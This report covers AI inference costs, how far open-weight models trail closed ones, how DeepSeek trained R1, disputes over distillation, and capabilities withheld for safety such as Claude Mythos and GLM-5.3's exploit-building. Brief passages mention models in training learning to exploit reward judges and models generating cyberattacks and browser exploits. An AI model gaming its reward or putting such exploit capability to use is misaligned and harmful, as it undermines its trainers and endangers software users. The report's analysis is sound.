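The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model outperformed the older one and needed about a tenth of the computing to train. MIRI chose the pair to check its estimate and found that they fit the 60-fold trend. But the newer model costs more to run, because the price per token is similar and it uses many more tokens to reason before it answers.

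Agents, which are models that work through a job in many steps, can use even more tokens. *The Harness Effect* (2026) explains that the software around the model usually resends the whole transcript at every step, so the total input grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 10-step job sends 55,000 tokens and a 100-step job sends about 5 million. Retries and dead ends add to the cost. Storing repeated text can cut its price to about a tenth, but long jobs remain expensive.

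At the frontier, these effects have outweighed the falling price of tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example, if tokens become ten times cheaper but a small gain in performance takes a hundred times as many, the best result costs ten times as much. On the science test, higher spending accounted for roughly half of the measured progress.

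A bill can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* separates this from spending more on the same task, and suggests comparing the cost with what a person would charge. That comparison depends on local wages. An agent that costs 8 dollars may be good value compared with an American analyst but poor value compared with a clerk in a low-wage country.

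### What a poor country can afford

The cost of a task currently varies widely between models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents on data analysis and calculated their costs from October 2026 list prices. A task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and 5.5 cents with a model from Z.AI's GLM series. The results weren't equally good, so these aren't prices for the same work, but they give an idea of what a government would face. At those prices, 5 million such tasks a year would cost about $42 million with GPT-6 Astra and $275,000 with the GLM model.

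A poor country has reason to wait if last year's models already do the job it needs well enough. If a ministry spends 1 million dollars on such a job this year, the same job would cost between 100,000 and 200,000 dollars next year at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found. If it used the same number of tokens and their price followed Zhu's market-wide trend, it would still pay about 600,000. To get either saving, the ministry would have to keep switching to newer models, since the old ones rarely become cheaper. It would have to test each replacement and adapt its systems to it, and a small government may have few people who can do this.

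Waiting helps less for work that needs the best models. By the time this year's best models are affordable, better ones will exist, and those may cost more to use than this year's do now. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the best capability may become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets. If a leader offers to pay for a poor country's computing, a promise of completed work would be safer for the recipient than a fixed number of tokens, because the number needed for a useful result can rise.

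Running costs do much less to prevent misuse. MIRI cites research in which a language model developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A criminal may need only a few successful attacks, while a health service has to pay for every patient, every year. A price per task that is trivial for the criminal can therefore be prohibitive for the health service, so a poor country may face the dangers of an open-weight model before it can afford many of the benefits.

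## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Falling costs allow open-weight developers to match closed models. Release dates and test scores show how quickly they have done so.

### Horizontal and vertical gaps

On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, was the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high on an index that combines many tests. On a chart of scores over time, those 64 days are the horizontal gap, and the vertical gap is the difference in points between the best open-weight model and the best closed model on the same day. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368, a vertical gap of 31 points.

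By then the horizontal gap had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without anyone publishing a better open-weight model. A lag measured only on release days is therefore shorter than one averaged over every day. If developers publish a new best open-weight model every T months, and each is L months behind when it comes out, the average lag over all days is L + T/2 months. If L is two and T is four, one analyst could correctly report a lag of two months and another a lag of four.

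Both kinds of figure cover only the capability levels that open-weight models have already reached, so they are only a guide to future lags. A capability that first appeared in Claude Fable 5.2 might stay scarce for two months or for a year.

The vertical gap depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the lag. In the earlier example with F and O, the same four-month lag produced a gap of twice as many points when the frontier rose twice as fast. So when progress speeds up, the vertical gap can widen even if open-weight developers take no longer to catch up.

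Models also improve in jumps, so one closed release can immediately widen the vertical gap without changing the horizontal gap. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure how far 23 open-weight models, each of which set a new open-weight record, lagged behind closed ones. In June 2026 the best of them, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released a week before GLM-5.2, scored nine points higher.

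Later that year the gap in scores widened while the gap in time shrank. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 57 and the leader at 60. By the time Tom's Hardware published *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind, at 47 against 65. Raschka's release-day lag, however, fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the wider score gap arose because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index. Raschka instead used the company's Progress Index, which keeps older and newer models on a common scale. The lag in days is the measure a government needs if it wants to know how long it can withhold a capability, though the score gap matters more to a buyer who wants the best model available.

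### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's combined measure of performance on many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 scores 158. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months and about 7 points since January 2023. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 points. Only a handful of models took the lead among open-weight models in those five months, so the extra month is weak evidence that the lag is growing.

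For each day in the 2026 period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The time since that date was the horizontal gap for the day, and Epoch AI averaged the gaps over the whole period. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counted as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples.

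The frontier has recently gained about 15 points a year on this index. At that pace a four-month lag should produce a vertical gap of 5 points, but Epoch AI found 8. The 5 per cent rule explains most of the difference, because it lets an open-weight model count as matching a closed model that is probably better. This shortens the horizontal gap but doesn't affect the vertical one, which Epoch AI calculates directly from the estimated scores. If an open-weight model had to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would be six months, which at 15 points a year is a gap of 7.5 points, close to the 8 Epoch AI found.

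Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, is an example. Its estimated score is 151.6, nearly two points below that of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. But their uncertainty ranges overlap (148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro), so Kimi K2.6 may well have counted as level under the 5 per cent rule. The six-month figure is therefore the better one for someone who needs an open-weight model at least as good as a particular closed one. Even that may understate the lag, because Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

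Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on them, includes only narrower comparisons after May 2026. In one, which tested reasoning about 60 photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled, open-weight models trailed by about seven months. They trailed by six to seven months in another, on cybersecurity.

### Performance on unfamiliar tests

Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which may raise its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do this more aggressively than closed ones.

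CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a large discrepancy of this kind when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the least flattering ones afterwards, even though a US agency might have an interest in making American models look good.

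To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from the statistics of school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted the abilities to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then expressed ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

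The gap between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 varied greatly from test to test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, the two scored 90 and 96 per cent respectively. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language, the two scored 44 and 78 per cent. On a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders had seen, they scored 46 and 79 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, which DeepSeek's model had seemed to match, scored 60 per cent on PortBench and 63 per cent on the puzzles.

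CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar pattern. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would make it no more than two months behind, but CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

| Open-weight model | Developer's own tests | Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | CAISI |
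|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 months | 2.2 months | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 2 months or less (coding) | 3.4 months | about 6 months |

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) gives some independent support to CAISI's second figure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues ran most of the paper's tests themselves, on multi-step programming, research and office tasks, and found that GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months.

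A wider set of tests also shows a longer lag on private benchmarks than on public ones. The lag on each benchmark is the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing the same score. In the first half of 2026, it was roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. On these figures, public tests would understate the lag by nearly a factor of two. The private figures may be too high, though, because closed developers had some access to a few of the supposedly private tests, which could have helped their models pass the thresholds early.

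Poor hosting could also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through an outside company instead of the developer's own service. If that company sets the model up badly, the model scores lower than it should. CAISI largely ruled out this problem by running the weights on its own servers and reproducing some of the developers' published scores. It still found lags of six and eight months, so hosting probably isn't the main explanation for the longer figures.

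People disagreed about Kimi K3 for similar reasons. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* suggested that the release had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* replied that the model did better on benchmarks than in practice, and that its preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. A country that downloads an open-weight model would have to build or find such software itself.

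Whether the lag is shrinking also depends on the measure. On yaroslavvb's chart, it fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. When each score threshold is timed separately, the lag was shortest in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer introduces a new kind of ability, such as step-by-step reasoning, and other developers then work out how to copy it. Open-weight models took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and between 5 and 6 months to match the first closed models that worked well as agents. Cloutier and colleagues conclude from only three cases that the catch-up time halves with each new kind of ability.

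### Closed models before their release

All these figures count from the day a closed model became publicly available. The lag that matters for withholding starts earlier, when a closed model first has the capability, even if only the developer's employees can use it. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Adding 114 days to CAISI's six-month figure for GLM-5.2 would give a lag of nearly ten months.

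Some closed models are never released, and Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results. The true frontier may therefore be higher than any public index shows, by an amount outsiders can't measure. A leader can still use the time before a model is made public to prepare defences, while its rivals haven't seen what the model can do.

The lag should also be measured to the date the weights are published, not the date the model is released, because the company can still refuse requests or close accounts until the weights are out. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government testers, Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July.

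### From a data centre to one graphics card

The best open-weight models are far too large for an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. A high-end consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. So after a capability first appears in an open-weight model, there is a second lag before a model with that capability can run on one such card. Then people can use it at home, where no hosting company can notice what they are doing.

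Epoch AI's latest figure, from August 2025, is that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. That period starts with the closed model's release, so it includes the time open-weight models take to match closed ones, which Epoch AI then put at three months on average. This leaves up to nine months between the open-weight release and a comparable model that runs on a consumer card, but the estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate studies.

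Small models have continued to improve since then. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has a version with 27 billion weights, which would need about 13.5 gigabytes in the same compact format. Willison (2026) compared this version with models of up to 1.7 trillion weights and called it "truly astonishing". This is one programmer's impression and doesn't measure the lag in months. Small models can also be tuned to public tests, so their scores deserve the same caution as those of larger ones.

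### A defensible range

For short, familiar tasks such as science questions, competition mathematics and standard coding exercises, a defensible estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by two to four months, counting from public release. For general capability, four to six months is a better estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla put the gap at three to six months in September 2026. For long or unfamiliar work, where the model can't have been trained on something very similar, the evidence suggests six to eight months and perhaps as many as ten. Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate of eight months falls within this range. Counting from the end of a closed model's training instead would add several months to each range.

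The shorter lags currently depend on Chinese developers. The leading American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals stopped publishing weights, the lag could grow by several months even if closed developers changed nothing.

A government that relies on withholding a capability should plan for the short end of the range of lags for that kind of task, since a single open-weight release can close the gap. A health ministry considering a free model should expect the long end, because its work will rarely resemble a public test.

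## DeepSeek-V3 and R1, from withheld method to free download

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. It did much better than earlier models on hard mathematics and programming. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a scoring system rewards the good ones, but it did not publish the method. It showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

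About four months later, anyone could download a comparable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. It released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and resell them with almost no conditions, and published a paper explaining how it had trained the model. According to CTV News, investors around the world sold technology shares because they worried that cheaper models threatened the leading American companies.

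OpenAI was already selling access to o1, so it had not judged the model too dangerous to share. The episode is therefore evidence of how quickly a follower can reproduce a withheld method, but not of what happens when a dangerous capability spreads.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, and it uses 37 billion of them for each token. Each main layer contains 256 small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and activates the eight highest-scoring ones, alongside a shared part that processes every token. If the router kept choosing the same few experts, the rest would be wasted, so DeepSeek lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) puts the share of weights used for each token at about an eighteenth. Using so few weights at a time makes V3 far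 cheaper to train than an ordinary model of the same size.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Its engineers used less precise 8-bit numbers for much of the work and arranged for the chips to exchange data while they were calculating. The main stage took less than two months. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company worked out the cost of the whole run:

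2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek states that the total excludes its earlier research and its experiments with designs, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. It leaves out the training of an early R1-series model as well. DeepSeek used examples from that model to improve V3's reasoning in the final stage of training, but it counts only 5,000 chip-hours for that stage, far too few to include training the earlier model.

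The figure is therefore a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent learning to build V3, but a better one to what the next follower would pay for computing, because a developer who has read DeepSeek's reports can skip many of its experiments.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. As the company explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it gave the model mathematics problems, programming tasks with tests, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself. It also did not use a second model as a judge at this stage, because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses instead of solving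 the problem.

For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and DeepSeek scored each answer against the others in its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the answer's reward. Training makes similar answers more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, ignoring format, correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 12 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer scores only +0.58. A correct answer therefore has more influence on a hard question, where few answers are correct. If all 16 answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

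An older method does something similar by training a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. Comparing answers within a group avoids the need for this second model, saving memory and computation. DeepSeek also limited how far a single update could change the model and penalised it for drifting too far from an earlier copy.

The result was R1-Zero, whose average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps. When DeepSeek had it answer each question several times and took the most common answer, the score reached 86.7 per cent. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check and revise its own work, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples at this stage. But the method needed a capable starting point, since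 a model that never finds a correct answer earns no useful reward. DeepSeek attributes V3-Base's ability to produce plausible solutions to the large amount of mathematics and code in its training data.

R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English and was often hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on several thousand readable examples, which it produced by selecting and rewriting correct answers from R1-Zero. It then repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek had the resulting model answer many more questions, kept about 600,000 correct answers, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set. A last round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and safety as well as reasoning. DeepSeek did need models to judge helpfulness and safety,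 but it used their preference scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit the scores when trained on them for longer.

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. This was distillation, with DeepSeek's own model as the teacher. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at the assumed price. At half a byte per weight, the version with 32 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. People with such a card could use a weaker model related to R1 at home from the start.

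The final reinforcement-learning runs took only 198 hours on 512 chips for R1-Zero and about 80 hours on the same number for R1. Producing the fine-tuning data brought the total to 147,000 chip-hours, about 5 per cent of what V3 had needed, at a cost of $294,000. That sum again leaves out preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with different chips. The method was cheap to apply for a company that already had a strong base model.

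### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 dated 17 December 2024. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces, competition programming (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
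| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot, editing code in several languages | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 measures available for both. R1 remained far behind o1 on factual questions. R1's gains over V3 were largest in competition mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer quickly. They were much smaller in practical software work, where DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning because checking each answer took too long.

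DeepSeek removed text that matched the test questions from its training data, but admits that paraphrased versions may have remained. Its results had some outside support. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two unnamed models.

R1 appeared about four months after o1-preview but only about a month after the version of o1 in the table. Cloutier and colleagues put the time to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model at 8.5 months, which would end in late May 2025, the month DeepSeek released an improved R1. Four months seems fair for mathematics and competition programming, but a stricter standard of all-round performance could justify 8.5 months.

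### How a follower catches up

OpenAI had withheld its particular method, but DeepSeek could draw on a large body of published research that covered most of the component techniques. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces V3's mixture of experts through a Google translation system of 2020, the French company Mistral's Mixtral model and DeepSeek's own paper of January 2024, and concludes that the design was not a sudden breakthrough. The group scoring simplified a reinforcement-learning method from 2017.

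OpenAI had also shown that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked, so other teams had good reason to keep adjusting their settings when an attempt failed. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* describes how Moonshot used reinforcement learning for the same purpose in Kimi k1.5, at about the same time as R1. The timing suggests that the method was not very hard to find once developers knew it existed. Even if a leading developer hides how it trained a model, it can hardly sell the model without revealing that such a model is possible.

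These advantages would have done little for a country without experienced developers. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors and more than 100 others. DeepSeek had already tested important parts of V3's design in its predecessor, V2, and its staff knew how to keep thousands of chips busy despite slow connections between them and which settings made training unstable.

DeepSeek also had the chips it needed. The United States stopped exports of the H800 to China in late 2023, but those already in Chinese data centres could still be used. The final reinforcement-learning runs for R1-Zero and R1 together took less than twelve days, a small part of the four months. A follower that already has a base model, a skilled team and a working cluster may need only a short time to add a new method.

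Distillation can save the follower much of the remaining work, especially if the stronger model's answers include its full reasoning, because the follower can then copy the steps as well as the result. Anthropic, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, argues that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities this way in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

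Distillation is also the route a leading developer can do most to obstruct, for example by hiding its model's reasoning. Better protection might have kept o1's abilities scarce for longer if DeepSeek depended on OpenAI's outputs, but it would have gained OpenAI little if DeepSeek depended on published research, its own staff and the knowledge that o1 worked.

### The dispute over distillation

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed account of R1 in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). In documents released with the article, the company's researchers stated that R1's success had not depended on training on rivals' outputs,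 according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

DeepSeek gives a more qualified answer in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. It says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models. But it found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by those models, and it accepts that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

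Outsiders can't verify DeepSeek's denial, because the company has released only samples of its training data. R1-Zero is stronger evidence. Its reinforcement learning used questions, checks on the final answers and the model's own attempts, so DeepSeek did not need o1's hidden reasoning for that stage, though V3-Base may still have benefited from OpenAI's models. Other developers can try the method. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature paper, said in Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand".

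American developers made broader accusations in 2026, many of them about newer models. In a letter to a US House committee on 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American research and said Chinese companies used intermediaries to get round its restrictions. Later that month, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and trained their models on over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of setting up another 25,000 accounts, according to vc.ru's *Китай «отмахнулся» от обвинений в незаконной дистилляции ИИ-моделей*. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

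If Anthropic's count is right, the three companies collected enough material to make a difference in training. Sixteen million exchanges is twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 and its smaller relatives. But many of the exchanges may have been useless for training, and the companies may have collected very unequal shares.

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Liu Bin of the Chinese foreign ministry complained, without naming the United States, that some countries overemphasize the subject. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers objected to the American claims in July. They cited the lack of evidence, and some also cited the model's technical innovations. Computer Weekly adds that American developers are also widely accused of training on other people's work without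 permission.

Anthropic says new safeguards have reduced the data that distillers can harvest from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. Anonymous sources told The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cautions that nobody has published account records, server logs or training data to confirm this, and that similar outputs do not prove copying. If the sources are right, Anthropic's safeguards diverted the distillers to a less guarded rival, so a leading developer could withhold a capability only if every developer with a comparable model protected theirs equally well.

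Distillation is well established, and developers commonly use it on their own models. Two American companies claim to have detected large unauthorised distillation campaigns. They know far more about their own accounts than outsiders do, but they have an interest in the outcome, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. There is no public evidence of how much any Chinese model owes to these campaigns. OpenAI's outputs may well have helped V3-Base through the web pages it learned from, but R1-Zero makes it unlikely that R1's reasoning depended on copying o1.

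### What became free, and what did not

People had downloaded R1 10.9 million times by September 2025 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. DeepSeek had also published a method that a developer with its own base model could apply for perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars of computing, not counting the cost of staff and failed attempts.

Running the full R1 still took expensive hardware. At one byte per weight it occupies 671 gigabytes, far more than any single chip of the time could hold. A newcomer training an equivalent of V3 from scratch would need a large cluster and would have to assemble its own training data.

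The download also lacked the separate filter that DeepSeek's online service uses to review suspicious conversations. On the company's own safety test, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent of questions without the filter and 8.5 per cent with it. DeepSeek recommends that others who offer R1 as a service build a similar system, but a private user can run the model without one.

R1's users had no claim on the next model either. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024, before R1 came out, and R1's users had to wait for DeepSeek or someone else to catch up again.

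Chinese developers continued to publish weights. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025, an updated R1 in May, and V4 Pro in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi models, Z.ai's GLM models and the MiMo series from the phone maker Xiaomi are also open-weight. R1's four-month lag was typical for mathematics and coding exercises, so neither its speed nor its release was a one-off. But the largest free models have become harder to run. Kimi K3 has about four times as many weights as R1 and needs about four times the memory at the same precision.

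R1 is less typical in that DeepSeek could easily check its answers. DeepSeek acknowledges that its method depends on reliable rewards, which are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. Dangerous abilities may therefore spread at different speeds. A program can quickly test whether an attack on a practice computer has succeeded, so reinforcement learning should suit hacking well. Testing whether a change to a virus works would take laboratory experiments, which are far too slow to provide millions of rewards. A follower might need longer to reproduce practical skill in biology, even though open-weight models already come close to closed ones on written biology tests.

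## Capabilities withheld for safety and how long they stayed scarce

A few cases of withholding were meant to keep people safe, unlike OpenAI's secrecy about o1. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and both times someone else published something comparable within about six months.

### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a passage of text fluently for several paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk, so it published only a small version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse, one with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August.

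Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a model the same size as the full GPT-2. They had followed OpenAI's description of its method, collected their own training text and used about $50,000 of cloud computing donated by Google. Their model did about as well as GPT-2 on standard tests. OpenAI released the original on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It had withheld the full model for nearly nine months, but the capability had stayed scarce for just over six.

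Gokaslan and Cohen were probably not the first to replicate GPT-2. OpenAI said in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, but nobody had yet published a full-size model. A capability stays scarce until a follower is willing to publish it, which may be some time after one is able to replicate it. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that it was still possible for one company to consider a model too dangerous to publish and for another to release its equivalent with minimal evaluation.

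The GPT-2 case provides little evidence about whether withholding prevents harm, because nobody showed that the full model was dangerous. Danger was easier to demonstrate in 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, giving it instead to selected defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something its makers never intended. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level and wanted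 defenders to have a head start. The defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

Anthropic did not have the capability to itself for long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a jump by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month was also among the largest it had ever measured. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by late June OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. It also points out that researchers could already find many of the flaws without Mythos. For those flaws, the model mainly saved skilled people's time.

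In June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards against misuse. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it began rolling out on 3 September. Astra was OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one step above "High". The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while vetted users can do more. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

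### How close open-weight models have come

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model during the delay. Anyone could download it by about the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, the capability had existed for about six and a half months by then.

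Fasano and colleagues wrote at the end of September that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the closest comparison from Anthropic's tests, which uses ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. On a separate set of Anthropic's own tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February, never did.

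Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it had some stake in this result. But Z.ai had issued its own warning, and Epoch AI found in October that the model was also effective against real software. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users.

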